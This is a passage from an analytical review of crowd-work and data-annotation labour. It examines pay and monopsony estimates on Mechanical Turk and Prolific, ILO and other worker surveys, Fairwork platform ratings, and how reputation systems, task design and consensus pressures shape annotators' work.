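The average requester in Hara and colleagues' data paid $11.58 an hour and the median one $4.57, much more than the typical worker earned, because some low-paying requesters posted huge numbers of tasks. One requester accounted for 405,709 tasks, about 13% of the paid tasks that workers completed. Pay also varied widely by type of work. Copying text from images paid a median of $1.13 an hour and evaluating videos $10.30, a ninefold gap that seems too large to be explained by difficulty alone. Tasks that required a qualification paid only slightly more on average, at $2.63 an hour compared with $2.45 for the rest.

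If workers could easily move to better tasks, requesters paying a dollar an hour should have struggled to find anyone. They may have found workers because the better tasks had run out, but economists would also suspect monopsony, a buyer's power to cut pay and keep most of its workers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law* (2020) argues that this power can exist even with many employers, free entry and no collusion. Richard Works, writing for the US Department of Labor, lists three sources of monopsony on platforms: the number of employers, the shortage of well-paid jobs, and workers' own preferences.

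Economists measure monopsony by the elasticity of labour supply to the individual employer, which is the percentage change in the labour an employer gets when it changes pay by 1%. If a requester cuts pay by 10% and loses 1% of its workers, the elasticity is 0.1. In a perfectly competitive market, the elasticity would be infinite, because any pay cut would make every worker leave.

The elasticity determines how far it pays to cut. An employer that lowers the wage slightly saves money on everyone who stays but loses the profit on everyone who goes. The most profitable wage is the one at which these effects balance, and it works out as:

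wage = value the worker adds × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)

If a worker adds $5 of value an hour, the most profitable wage for the employer is $4.55 when the elasticity of labour supply to the employer is 10, $2.50 when it is 1, and 45 cents when it is 0.1. The markdown is the percentage by which the wage falls short of the value added. For labour markets in general, *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses, puts the markdown at about 12%, which corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 7.

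Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated the elasticity for Mechanical Turk in two ways. They collected data on many posted tasks and used machine learning to separate differences in reward from other differences between the tasks. Otherwise, workers who avoid a well-paid task because it is long or tedious could seem not to care about pay. They also reanalysed five experiments with randomised payment, which avoids this problem. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* calls random variation in wages the cleanest test of employer power. If employers have such power, only some workers leave when their pay is lower, and the firm can still recruit.

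Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, with little variation. By the formula above, that implies a markdown of about 91%, so a worker would receive 9 cents of each dollar she adds. That figure is hard to take literally, because someone earning $2 an hour would have to be worth $22 an hour to the requester, which seems implausible for much of the work on the site. The markdown also assumes that requesters used their power to the full, which the elasticity doesn't measure because it describes only how workers responded. Many requesters probably did not, because they wanted answers quickly, cared about their ratings on Turkopticon or thought very low pay was wrong. Dube and colleagues' result is much better evidence that requesters could have paid less than of how much value they kept.

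### Newer estimates, and evidence that workers gain

Adamo and Cantarella measured a different elasticity, how much the hours people work on Prolific as a whole respond to pay. Workers put in roughly 8 to 10% more hours when they expected 10% higher pay, but only about 3 to 4% more when pay turned out 10% higher than they had expected.

The same people took part in an experiment. They searched grids of emojis for particular symbols, at a price per grid that varied at random, and could stop whenever they liked. Here the price stayed on the screen, and an unexpected 10% change in it changed their working time by more than 11%. In their ordinary work, those who accurately remembered what they had earned responded about as strongly as in the experiment. Adamo and Cantarella conclude that many workers don't notice when their pay changes.

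A single requester should face a higher elasticity than a whole platform, because workers can switch to another requester's task without logging off. The 0.1 for Mechanical Turk therefore looks surprisingly low beside the Prolific figures. The two groups may not be comparable, since the Prolific workers were all in Britain and 79% of them were employed elsewhere. But inattention could also play a part, because a requester can offer low pay and still attract workers if they can't easily tell what a task pays per hour until they have done it.

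Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about platforms for short-term remote work. They estimate that workers captured a substantial share of the surplus because their wages were well above their costs, even though job seekers far outnumbered jobs. Candidates did not compete directly because they differed from one another and clients found it hard to search through them. These conditions are less likely to protect people who draw boxes around cars in images, since a requester has little reason to care which of them does the work.

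"Surplus" here means both sides' total gain from a transaction, not Marx's surplus value. A worker who would accept $2 an hour and gets $3 has gained a dollar, even if the client sells her hour's work for $10. Low elasticity can imply that workers make such gains. If it were 0.1 at every level of pay, halving the price of a task would drive away only about 7% of the workers, so the other 93% would have done it for half as much. Requesters can therefore have a great deal of power over pay while most workers still gain from taking the task.

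### Monopsony or control?

Monopsony theory explains why a buyer can pay little for labour, while labour process theory mainly explains how the buyer gets enough work for that pay. Both consider workers' power to leave. Smith's "mobility power" and the economists' elasticity both depend on a worker's alternatives, so a finding that people with few alternatives earn less supports both explanations.

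Their predictions differ more clearly if a platform introduces a minimum price. In the simplest monopsony model, a moderate minimum raises pay and attracts more workers, and requesters still find it profitable to use them. Labour process theory suggests that requesters will try to recover the cost by getting more work for the money, for example by putting six photographs in a task instead of five, shortening the time limit or checking answers more strictly. A researcher could test this by comparing logs of the same kinds of task before and after the change. Comparing pay per task would not be enough, because it could rise while pay per photograph stayed the same.

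If many more requesters bid for the same workers, monopsony theory predicts that pay will rise towards the value they add, but gives no particular reason to expect monitoring to change. Labour process theorists would expect requesters to keep trying to control pace and quality however much they paid. Neither an hourly wage nor an elasticity shows who keeps the difference between the value of the work and its price.

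The gap between the time an employer buys and the work it gets is the part of labour process theory that experiments can test most directly. For *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2026) paid 3,030 Prolific workers to type out sentences for five minutes. Everyone received $1, and most could also choose between an extra 3 cents for each correct sentence and an extra fixed sum. Herbst varied the fixed sum at random from 10 cents to $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour. A control group had no choice and received the piece rate.

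Slow typists have more reason to choose the fixed sum, so simply comparing the two kinds of worker would not show the effect of the payment itself. Herbst used the random offers to isolate that effect, and found that fixed pay reduced output by about 9%, or 61 cents' worth of typing an hour against an average of $7.00. When he unexpectedly raised some workers' fixed pay to the $21 maximum just before they started, their output hardly changed.

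The gap exists even in a five-minute job, but it is small. Clients on Prolific can reject poor work and damage a worker's record, which gave the workers a reason to keep typing. Five minutes also leaves little time to get bored or to learn how little effort a client will tolerate, so the gap could be considerably larger over a month in an annotation office.

Herbst's results also suggest that employers may prefer piecework even if it doesn't make people work harder, because a modest hourly wage tends to attract slower workers. Among workers who all ended up being paid $21 an hour, those who had accepted the lowest fixed offers produced $4.62 worth of typing an hour, compared with $6.56 for those who had accepted the highest.

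But this explains only part of the piecework on platforms. Herbst estimated that 55% of the workers he studied would give up some expected earnings for the security of fixed pay, and that 49% would receive it in a competitive market. If hourly pay could be viable for about half of such workers, slow typists can't be the only reason most platforms pay by the piece. Piece rates also leave workers unpaid for searching, waiting and rejected answers, the explanation Howcroft and Bergvall-Kåreborn emphasised.

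## Surveys of crowd workers and audits of platforms

Logs can show how long a worker searched for a task, but researchers have to ask her whether she has a degree, another job or a sick parent at home. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, ran the best-known survey in two rounds, in 2015 and 2017. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) reports answers from about 3,500 people in 75 countries who worked on five English-language platforms: Amazon Mechanical Turk, CrowdFlower, Clickworker, Microworkers and Prolific. Six Silberman, one of its five authors, had helped to create Turkopticon.

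Nobody has a list of the world's crowd workers from which to draw a random sample. The ILO team therefore posted the questionnaire as a paid task at different times of day and took whoever accepted it first. On Mechanical Turk, it admitted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an acceptance rate of at least 95%. The 2017 survey had 3,345 participants, and the team excluded 995 of them because they had not finished, had failed attention checks or had answered more than once. It excluded 18% of respondents in North America but 48% in Africa, so the African results come from a more heavily filtered group.

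### What the ILO respondents earned

The team asked people what they earned in a typical week and how many hours they worked, paid and unpaid. In 2017 they averaged $4.43 per hour of paid work, or $3.31 when the team also counted time spent on searching, qualifying tests and rejected tasks. The typical worker earned less than the average:

| Platform, 2017 | Median per paid hour | Median per hour, paid and unpaid |
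| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical Turk, United States | $7.50 | $5.63 |
| Prolific | $4.55 | $3.56 |
| Clickworker | $3.19 | $2.13 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | $2.14 | $1.67 |
| CrowdFlower | $1.50 | $1.11 |
| Microworkers | $1.60 | $1.01 |
| All five platforms | $3.00 | $2.16 |

The bottom row depends on how many people the team recruited from each place. The team deliberately sought extra Indian workers on Mechanical Turk, who made up 52% of respondents from that site but only about 18% of its workforce. If Americans and Indians had responded in proportion to their numbers on the site, mean pay on Mechanical Turk, counting unpaid time, would have been about $5.76 an hour instead of $4.56. The figures for single platforms are therefore more useful than the total.

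The ILO survey's pay figures are much higher than those from logs of workers' activity. In the survey, 36% of Americans on Mechanical Turk earned at least the federal minimum wage after counting unpaid time, compared with about 4% of workers in the plug-in data that Hara and colleagues collected. Much of the gap is probably due to the ILO's entry rule, which excluded beginners, whereas the median worker in the logs had spent only about six hours on tasks. Survey respondents may also forget some of their hours. The two methods give closer results for the effect of unpaid time. Counting it lowered average pay by a quarter in the ILO survey and lowered median pay by about as much in Toxtli and colleagues' logs.

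Clickworker advertised average earnings of $9 an hour. Only 7% of the ILO's respondents there made that much when unpaid time counted.

Rani, Dhir and colleagues widened the ILO's research in a 2021 report that covered some 12,000 workers in 100 countries, including taxi drivers and couriers. Average pay was $7.60 an hour on freelance platforms and $3.30 on microtask platforms. The microtask figure is so close to the 2017 average that both may come from the same survey, in which case the new figure doesn't confirm the old one. Freelancers in developing countries earned 60% less than those in developed countries, even after the team controlled for task type and workers' basic characteristics.

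### Who does the work, and why

The ILO's respondents were highly educated. In 2017, 37% had a bachelor's degree and another 20% had a postgraduate degree. Among Indian respondents on Mechanical Turk, 92% had one or the other. Most of their tasks did not require a degree. About 65% of respondents answered surveys or took part in experiments, and 32% did transcription. Only 8% reported tasks associated with training AI, although some of the transcription and data collection may also have been used for training. The survey is therefore good evidence about microtask platforms in 2017 but weaker evidence about data work as a whole.

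When asked for their most important reason for doing crowd work, 32% of respondents said they wanted to add to the pay from another job, and 22% said they preferred to work from home. About 32% called crowd work their main source of income, but based on their answers to Berg and colleagues' questions about other jobs and earnings, it was the main personal income of 56%. Some of these people may have had a spouse who earned more.

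Only 7% of respondents were dissatisfied with crowd work. Questions about satisfaction tend to reflect how people feel about the work itself and their autonomy more than how they feel about pay. Despite this low dissatisfaction, about 88% wanted more crowd work, and over 60% wanted more work of other kinds.

Almost nine in ten surveyed workers had had work rejected or payment refused, and only 12% thought all their rejections were justifiable. This can be true even though requesters rejected just 0.6% of tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs. If rejections fall at random at that rate, someone who has done 500 tasks has a 95% chance of at least one. Most workers report an unfair rejection, but this is a poor measure of how much income they lose to rejections.

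### Who doesn't answer

Berg and colleagues thought that the people who volunteered were probably keener than others to voice an opinion. Working hours also bias the sample, because someone who spends 40 hours a week on a platform is far more likely to see the survey than someone who spends four. If a site has 100 people who work 40 hours and 900 who work four, and the chance of answering is proportional to hours online, the full-timers are 10% of the workforce but 53% of the respondents. The ILO's respondents averaged 24.5 hours a week, so the survey probably overstates how many crowd workers depend on the income.

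Surveys also miss people who have quit. Suppose 100 people try a platform, 60 dislike it and leave, and three of the 40 who stay are unhappy. A survey of those 40 would find 7.5% dissatisfied, although 63% of those who tried the work disliked it. The real share of leavers who were disappointed is unknown, but turnover is high. On Clickworker and Microworkers, 60% of the ILO's respondents had done crowd work for less than a year.

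Like the logs, these surveys miss annotators who work only in a vendor's office. Workers also rarely know what a client gained from their work, so even a survey of a perfect random sample couldn't measure surplus value.

### Newer surveys in Egypt and the United States

DiPLab, a research group that Casilli and Tubaro co-founded, has surveyed data workers in France (2019), Brazil (2023) and nine European countries (2024). For *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), the group posted an Arabic questionnaire of 133 questions as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024 and received 639 complete responses. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. They had most often worked on Microsoft's UHRS platform.

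The surveyed workers earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms and $1.22 an hour. Nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month, and many workers' earnings varied greatly from month to month. Even so, three-quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills, and 83% gave financial necessity as their main motive.

Raymond and colleagues compare the $1.22 with $4.43, which they mistakenly give as the ILO's average for developing countries. The $4.43 covered all countries and counted only paid time. A fairer comparison is the ILO's 2017 average for Africa, which was $1.33 an hour with unpaid time included. Pay may well have stagnated since then, especially after inflation, but these figures don't show a collapse.

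*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. It focuses mainly on people who work for contractors to large technology companies, such as a man who rates Google search results. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if they have work every week. A quarter relied on public assistance.

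Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours makes $11.76 an hour. Waiting is a problem for some contractors' staff as well as for people who pick tasks from an open list.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The waiting and insecurity do seem similar, but the American pay of $15 is about twelve times the Egyptian average, a far larger gap than living costs are likely to explain. Contented workers also have less reason to fill in a union's questionnaire, so the 86% who worried about meeting their financial responsibilities may not be typical of the industry.

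### Women, care and the "triple burden"

Women made up a third of the ILO's respondents in 2017, but a fifth in developing countries, and 24% in Egypt. Either 13% or 15% of women in the ILO survey (the report gives both figures) said they did crowd work mainly because they could only work from home, compared with 5% of men. Women with children under six averaged 20 hours a week on platforms, often in the evening or at night.

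Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, argues that women annotators in Latin America face three burdens: unpaid care, precarious income and unpredictable platform work. One annotator, a mother of two in Caracas, logs on to Remotasks at four in the morning. If she is fifteen minutes late, the tasks may be gone, and she then checks the screen all day between caring for her child and her mother. For workers like her, the flexibility that platforms advertise means being available most of the time for work that may not come.

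Mushro's account of how care and unpaid waiting make each other worse is plausible, but the survey behind it is very small. Mushro, who is affiliated with the annotation company Sapien AI, surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025, partly by asking respondents to pass the survey on. The paper reports that 68.8% were women, which is impossible with 30 people. The figure would fit 11 out of 16, so some questions probably had far fewer answers. Nearly all the respondents from Mechanical Turk and the survey service Qualtrics were men, so the women came mainly through chat groups and personal contacts. Their high share results from the recruitment and does not show that women do most of the annotation in the region.

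The women complained most often of low pay, missing benefits and a shortage of tasks. Men in the larger surveys made much the same complaints. To show that the burden is specific to women, Mushro would need to compare them with men who have similar duties at home. Several of the women did not report any discrimination.

There is also little evidence of a gender gap in hourly pay. On most of the platforms the ILO surveyed, the difference between men and women in 2017 was not statistically significant after controlling for education, experience and similar characteristics. Prolific was the exception. In Egypt, women earned about 9% less than men but also worked about 9% fewer hours, so their hourly pay was nearly the same. Women there seem to have worked harder to get it, since 51% of them looked for new tasks more than once a day, compared with 38% of men. Women's disadvantage probably has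 less to do with how much tasks pay than with how much free time women have to find them.

### Scoring the platforms

Fairwork (2025), a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, rates platforms on five principles covering pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its funders include the German development ministry. Researchers read a platform's published terms, question its managers and survey its workers. Each principle is worth two points. Researchers award a point only if they find clear evidence, and a platform can't get the second point for a principle without the first.

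| Score out of 10 | Platforms, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | ComeUp, Elharefa, Translated |
| 7 | Creative Words, Terawork |
| 5 | Prolific |
| 4 | SoyFreelancer |
| 3 | Appen |
| 2 | Fiverr, Remotasks |
| 1 | Clickworker, PeoplePerHour, Upwork |
| 0 | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Freelancer, Microworkers |

Freelance marketplaces and translation companies scored highest, and the platforms best known for data work scored poorly. Only four of the 16 platforms earned the point for paying most workers at least their local minimum wage, and none earned the point for collective bargaining.

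A low Fairwork score doesn't always mean that a platform's practices are poor. Managers who ignore Fairwork's questions make it harder for their platform to earn points, whatever its practices. Appen supplied evidence of a minimum wage policy but got no credit for it, because it had not earned the preceding point, which requires platforms to pay on time and for all completed work. Comparisons between years are also risky. Fairwork revised its standards in 2024, which may explain some of the drop in Prolific's score since the previous round, when it came first with seven points.

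High scores need even more caution. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from one point to eight after it rewrote its terms in consultation with the Fairwork team. It promised, among other things, to keep rates above the local minimum wage and to let workers redo rejected jobs. The team says it still has to check whether the new rules help workers in practice.

Its own survey suggests that the ratings are better evidence of what platforms have put in writing than of how they treat workers. Among 776 workers in 100 countries, 31% had experienced non-payment and 38% late payment. Eight of the 16 platforms earned the point for a fair disciplinary process, which includes a way to appeal, yet 40% of workers did not know of any appeal process.

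Remotasks began paying workers for the time they spend loading and reviewing a task before they start to annotate. This bears on the labour process critique, because platforms would have no reason to do it if they profited from every unpaid minute and lost nothing by taking it. But Remotasks made the change during Fairwork's assessment, so it may show only that the company cares about its reputation.

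### Is it better than the alternatives?

These surveys offer a good deal of support for defenders of crowd work. Few of the ILO's respondents were dissatisfied, and many valued choosing their hours. About a fifth had a long-term health condition, and some of them, like people who look after a parent or child, could hardly take a job outside the home. In Latin America, 22% said they did crowd work mainly because it paid better than the other jobs they could get.

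When Berg and colleagues adjusted pay on Mechanical Turk for the cost of living, the median Indian worker earned about as much as the median American worker. This adjustment accounts for local prices but doesn't show what an Indian graduate could have earned elsewhere.

*Good gigs if you get them* (Kässi and Melia, 2023) uses a large freelance platform's records for 2018 and 2019, when about 28,000 Indians completed some 115,000 projects there. Typical hourly pay was five to six times that of a new graduate in India. But around two-thirds of the Indians who applied for work got none, and 90% of those who did get work completed fewer than six projects a year. The hourly rate also leaves out time spent on applications. The platform's minimum of $3 an hour excluded most microtasks, so the findings can't be assumed to apply to image labelling.

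The Egyptian figures show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Data workers earned $1.22 an hour, somewhat more than the national average of $1.01, but most had degrees, so their realistic alternatives may have paid better than that average. Raymond and colleagues stress that monthly platform income was less than half the minimum wage of roughly $147, but this compares about 12 hours of work a week with a full-time job. Forty hours a week at $1.22 would bring in about $211 a month, more than the average Egyptian salary. The main problem seems to be too little work, although the hourly rate might fall if everyone tried to do more.

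So the claim that crowd work makes people poorer is doubtful, at least for those who find enough of it. They may still be exploited. Suppose an Egyptian labeller could earn $1.01 an hour elsewhere, earns $1.22 on a platform, and adds $3 of value an hour after other costs. She is 21 cents an hour better off, and the client and the platform share the remaining $1.78. A comparison with local wages measures only the 21 cents. Marx's rate of surplus value is 146% ($1.78 divided by $1.22), and it would be the same if her alternative paid nothing.

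Wright's definition also requires the worker to be worse off. Since Wright is concerned with exclusion from productive resources, the relevant comparison is with an arrangement in which the worker had a share in the platform or the finished dataset, rather than with losing the job, which would plainly leave her worse off than she is now. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders comes from their using different baselines.

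Defenders reply that the client did not create the Egyptian labour market, and that if it had to pay $2 an hour it might buy from someone else or use software, and the worker would lose her 21 cents. This is a serious argument against some remedies, such as a high minimum price in one country alone, but it doesn't show that the present division is fair. Its strength depends on how many clients would leave if prices rose, which surveys of workers can't measure.

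It is similarly hard to tell from surveys how much workers value flexibility. In the ILO survey, 43% of respondents worked at night and 36% worked seven days a week, some because it suited them and some because that was when tasks appeared. When a worker names working from home as her main reason for doing crowd work, we can't tell from her answer whether she would give up nothing for it, a few cents an hour, or half her wage.

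## Interviews, workplace observation and workers' own inquiries

Interviewers can ask workers to explain the patterns that surveys record, for example what someone who labels pictures at midnight thinks would happen if she stopped. In *Brave New Digital Work*, Gerber and Krzywdzinski (2019) used interviews to find out how platforms get reliable work from people whom no manager can see and who can leave at any time. They studied 15 platforms, interviewed 32 people, and read the platforms' homepages and community pages. Some platforms handled microtasks and others larger jobs, such as design contests and software projects. Both kinds used three means of control: direct control of the task, reputation systems and community building. Earlier researchers had studied these separately or overlooked them.

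Probably fewer than half of those interviews were with workers. _Crowdworker*innen zwischen Autonomie und Kontrolle_ (Gerber, 2020) lists 19 interviews with platform staff and 13 with crowd workers on 15 platforms, which add up to the same 32. Several publications therefore seem to share one set of interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Staff can explain how they intend a system to work, but they are a less reliable source on how it affects the people who use it.

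### Control through the design of the task

In *Reversed Solutionism*, Heiland (2019) studied labour control by doing the work himself. He opened accounts on four platforms between August and October 2018, took notes and screenshots, and sometimes did a job badly to see what would happen. On Mechanical Turk, he accepted a picture-marking task with a 30-minute limit, marked half the pictures and let the time run out. The site removed him from the task, saved none of his work and paid him nothing. On Figure Eight, a microtask platform formerly called CrowdFlower, a few minor mistakes in an opening quiz excluded him from a job.

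Heiland calls such control "algocratic", a term from the sociologist A. Aneesh that means rule by code. A manager who writes a rule has to catch the people who break it, but a programmer can prevent other actions by leaving out the buttons for them. This part of crowd work fits Braverman's analysis best, because someone else has done the planning and the worker often sees only a fragment, such as a snippet of a recording, without learning who the client is or what the whole is for.

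Krzywdzinski, Gerber and Evers (2018), in *The Social Consequences of the Digital Revolution*, report from the same research project that other crowd workers, platform staff or clients did most of the checking by hand, with automated tests only as a supplement. Companies had standardised the work but still needed people to supervise it. One microtask worker told Gerber that having anonymous crowd workers judge her was like having a new boss every day, except that you could at least talk to a boss.

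Writers on digital control often mention software that takes screenshots and counts keystrokes. Upwork offers clients such a tool for hourly jobs. It captures the screen at a random moment in every ten-minute segment and shows the client how much the freelancer clicked, scrolled and typed. One company gave Heiland a poor rating because his activity figures were low, although the job needed only occasional use of the computer. Gerber found no such surveillance on the platforms in her study. What an employer monitors depends a good deal on how it pays, since a client who pays per picture has little reason to care how often the worker clicks.

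### Reputation scores

An employee of a design platform told Gerber that its reputation score used more than 30 variables, most of them trade secrets. Such scores help determine which jobs a person sees. A worker on one microtask platform was formally free to refuse work, but she explained that if she left a job invitation for three days without giving a reason, her rating and her pay suffered.

Heiland distinguishes a "technological fix", the control built into a platform's software, from an "organisational fix", a market inside the platform where workers compete for status instead of bidding on price. He argues that critics of platforms have paid too much attention to the first and too little to the second. Clients' power to rate and reject work is part of the organisational fix, because the platform turns their judgements into a status that affects the worker's next job.

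After doing just six jobs on Figure Eight poorly or leaving them unfinished, he lost several badges and could find almost no acceptable work. On Upwork, after several bad jobs, he had to complete six successfully at substandard pay to repair his score. Suppose a freelancer does the same, taking $12 for each of six jobs that would normally pay $20. She loses $48, but a log of unpaid time would not show the loss because she is paid for every hour. Upwork's clients can also leave private feedback, in which even a 9 out of 10 may lower a freelancer's score.

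A worker can't take her status on one platform to another, which gives her a reason to stay. When that status depends on how she ranks against other users, it also keeps her working. On Jovoto, a platform for designers, companies could reserve better-paid contests for the top 10% of users, so 90% would be excluded however hard everyone worked.

This resembles Friedman's "responsible autonomy", except that platforms offer workers status without security. Heiland thinks workers cooperate because they fear losing their place, rather than out of loyalty as in Friedman's account.

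He also concludes that software control weakens and status competition grows as work becomes more skilled, except in creative work, where both are weak. Four platforms are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Jovoto had just under 90,000 users and Upwork about 14 million, so the difference between them may be due to size. Gerber found that platforms for complex jobs used more elaborate algorithms to decide who saw which job, which suggests that software control may change form as work becomes more skilled, rather than weaken. Heiland argues more convincingly that clients can't give much weight to a worker's score if she is the only person on the platform who can do the job.

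### Community as management

Many platforms run forums, chats and feedback pages for their workers. According to Krzywdzinski and colleagues, members train newcomers, answer questions, judge each other's entries and report spam and plagiarism. Badges and "likes" encourage them, at no cost to the client or the platform. An employer with an office would have to pay trainers and supervisors to do much of this.

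A designer on an innovation platform told Gerber how he dealt with such expectations. The platform counted community activity towards his reputation because it advertised collaboration to its clients. He therefore liked 20 entries, wrote ten comments and did no more. He regarded this as part of the job.

In *Community building on crowdwork platforms*, Gerber (2021) found that some companies tightly controlled their community spaces while others allowed more interaction, but none of the spaces seemed to give workers more power. The spaces passed managerial tasks to the crowd, and workers who organised themselves did so mainly to cope with the system. Workers may still have found the help useful. In Gerber's 2020 survey, 58% of microtask workers disagreed that they were often left alone with their problems. One worker on a platform whose only channel was e-mail said that answers tended to arrive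 after the project had ended.

Community building fits Burawoy's account better than Braverman's, since it relies on people taking part willingly. The ten dutiful comments show its limits. When a company rewards participation, workers may only go through the motions, which leaves the company with the same problem of securing real effort, now in the forum.

### Do workers consent?

Most of the 1,131 crowd workers in Gerber's survey, all in Germany or the United States, approved of the reputation systems:

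| Share of respondents | Microtask platforms | Platforms for larger projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See their score as recognition | 66% | 80% |
| See it as a burden | 28% | 27% |
| Consider its calculation unfair | 8% | 12% |
| Make an effort to keep it high | 73% | 84% |
| Fit their hours to the jobs, including nights and weekends | 56% | 76% |

Gerber concludes that even elaborate software is not enough to retain a mobile workforce, so platforms also need workers' consent. They obtain it by leaving workers some freedom while controlling what they know. For example, a worker can choose when to work and which of the available jobs to take, but she doesn't know which jobs the platform has hidden from her.

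Burawoy's machinists played a game against the bonus system, and playing it kept them from questioning the system itself. This is what he meant by consent, which is more specific than approval. Crowd workers play similar games. Three designers told Gerber about informal networks whose members liked each other's work to raise their scores, and 27% of microtask workers agreed at least partly that there were enough ways to trick the system. A client on Upwork helped Heiland raise his apparent hourly rate by recording one hour of work instead of two for the same total pay. Gerber suggests that such tricks may stabilise exploitation, as they did in Burawoy's factory.

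She also interviewed people who had stopped playing. A software tester found the ranking motivating until strangers appeared at the top and the rules changed. He said he no longer cared, as long as he could earn money. Many interviewees did not know their score or thought it made no difference. Others worried when jobs became scarce, because they couldn't tell whether demand had fallen or the platform was punishing them for earlier work. Working harder out of such worry is closer to Burawoy's "despotic" regime than to his idea of work as a game. The survey supports the claim that workers consent in the everyday sense, but there is little evidence that games hide exploitation from crowd workers.

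The survey also reached the people most likely to approve. Some platforms distributed it by mailing list or as a paid job, and the number of respondents per platform ranged from one to almost 300. Like other surveys of crowd workers, it missed those who had quit, including anyone who left because of a bad score. Many respondents had other income, which makes it easier to agree with the worker who said that nobody forces you to do this. About 64% of the microtask workers agreed at least partly that they had enough alternatives if they disliked the conditions. An annotator in Caracas who relies on one platform to pay the rent might well answer differently.

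The wording of survey questions matters too. In a separate survey that Heiland cites, 62% of workers on Figure Eight said that their ratings were fair more than half the time. Workers could give that answer even if two in five of their ratings were unfair.

### Guessing what the client wants

Written instructions rarely settle every case, so an annotator often has to decide whether to give her own answer or the one she thinks the client expects. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that workers in insecure positions put compliance with the requester before their honest judgement to avoid financial penalties.

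This incentive can be strong. Suppose three workers judge whether a joke is offensive, and each earns 10 cents unless both of the others disagree with her, in which case she gets nothing. One worker finds the joke offensive but thinks each of the others has an independent 80% chance of answering "not offensive". If she answers honestly, both will contradict her 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so her expected pay is 3.6 cents. If she gives the answer she expects from them, both will contradict her only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and her expected pay is 9.6 cents. Having her answer rejected may also lower her approval rate.

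For many tasks this does no harm. If a client wants reflections of cyclists left unmarked, the client's preference is the correct answer. But it causes problems when people reasonably differ, such as over what counts as hate speech. If workers hide their disagreement, the dataset will look more reliable than it is, and its buyer may treat a guess about the majority's opinion as proof of whether a joke is hate speech.

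Neither Braverman nor Burawoy describes this very well. In Braverman's account, managers tell workers exactly what to do. Here, workers have lost the authority to decide but aren't told what the decision is, so they have to infer it. This can take a lot of judgement, but of a different kind from what the client thinks it is buying.

A rejection can take up a worker's time even when she still gets paid. About 72% of microtask workers in Gerber's survey denied that they repeatedly went unpaid for finished work. On most of the platforms she studied, a rejection led to unpaid corrections rather than lost pay. One worker had to stay available for questions because his work would lapse after twelve hours if he didn't reply. But about half of the microtask workers said they could have a rejection reviewed only partly or not at all, so they had reason to put some effort into guessing correctly the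 first time.

Annotators increasingly check labels that software has produced instead of writing their own. Munir and colleagues report that people are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the thinking needed to reject it. This creates a new version of the old problem of getting effort from workers. If the software is right 95% of the time, an annotator who approves every label without looking will be too, which would meet the minimum accuracy target at Sama's centres. A client could catch her by planting known errors, but ordinary accuracy figures would not show that she hadn't checked the labels.

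### American and Indian workers on Mechanical Turk

*Being A Turker*, by Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues, examines what Mechanical Turk workers wrote to each other rather than what they told an interviewer. One of the team spent seven months and more than 200 hours reading Turker Nation, a forum where most members lived in the United States. Earlier researchers had found the pay so low that some of them doubted workers who said they did it for money. The forum posts gave little reason for that doubt. Members enjoyed some tasks, and a few would accept slightly less pay for an interesting one, but they treated Mechanical Turk as a labour market.

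In a discussion of their 2012 earnings, members reported making from about $50 to about $15,000. The best-paid earned roughly as much as a full-time job at the federal minimum wage would pay ($15,080 a year), but did not say how many hours they had worked. One member did tasks in the evenings and, with the boss's permission, during quiet periods at another job because that employer had cut everyone's pay, but would much rather have had the old salary back.

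Members also set themselves targets, such as $10 a day or twice last year's total. These look like the production targets of Burawoy's machinists, but the members who set them also openly disputed the rules. One argued that colleagues who worked for fun were ideal for requesters and held down pay for everyone else. Many thought workers had a responsibility to refuse bad prices. On Turker Nation, playing the game did not stop people from questioning it. A forum probably makes this easier than a shop floor does, because it gives people a place to discuss the game when they aren't playing it.

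*Turking in a Global Labour Market* (Martin, O'Neill and colleagues, 2016) compares American and Indian workers through interviews, observation and forum posts. It focuses on the organising workers must do before they can earn anything, and on how each group understood the other. Nearly all dealings went through Amazon's site, so its design strongly shaped what both groups could know about their shared market.

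The earlier study notes that $15,000 a year would be a good wage in India. But at $1.67 an hour, the median for Indian workers in the ILO's 2017 survey, earning that much would take almost 9,000 hours, more than there are in a year. The high earners on Turker Nation are therefore a poor guide to what most Indians could earn on the site. They are not typical of Americans either, since people who join a forum and post their earnings are likely to take the work more seriously than those who try it for an afternoon.

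### In a vendor's office

Employees of managed vendors face an older kind of control, with supervisors and accuracy targets. Sama's staff redid faulty batches as part of their paid job, whereas a platform worker may have to make corrections without pay. An employer that pays for slow and repeated work has more reason to watch the pace than a platform does. Vendor employees are therefore likely to have less unpaid time than platform workers but more supervision, and reducing unpaid time may lead to closer supervision.

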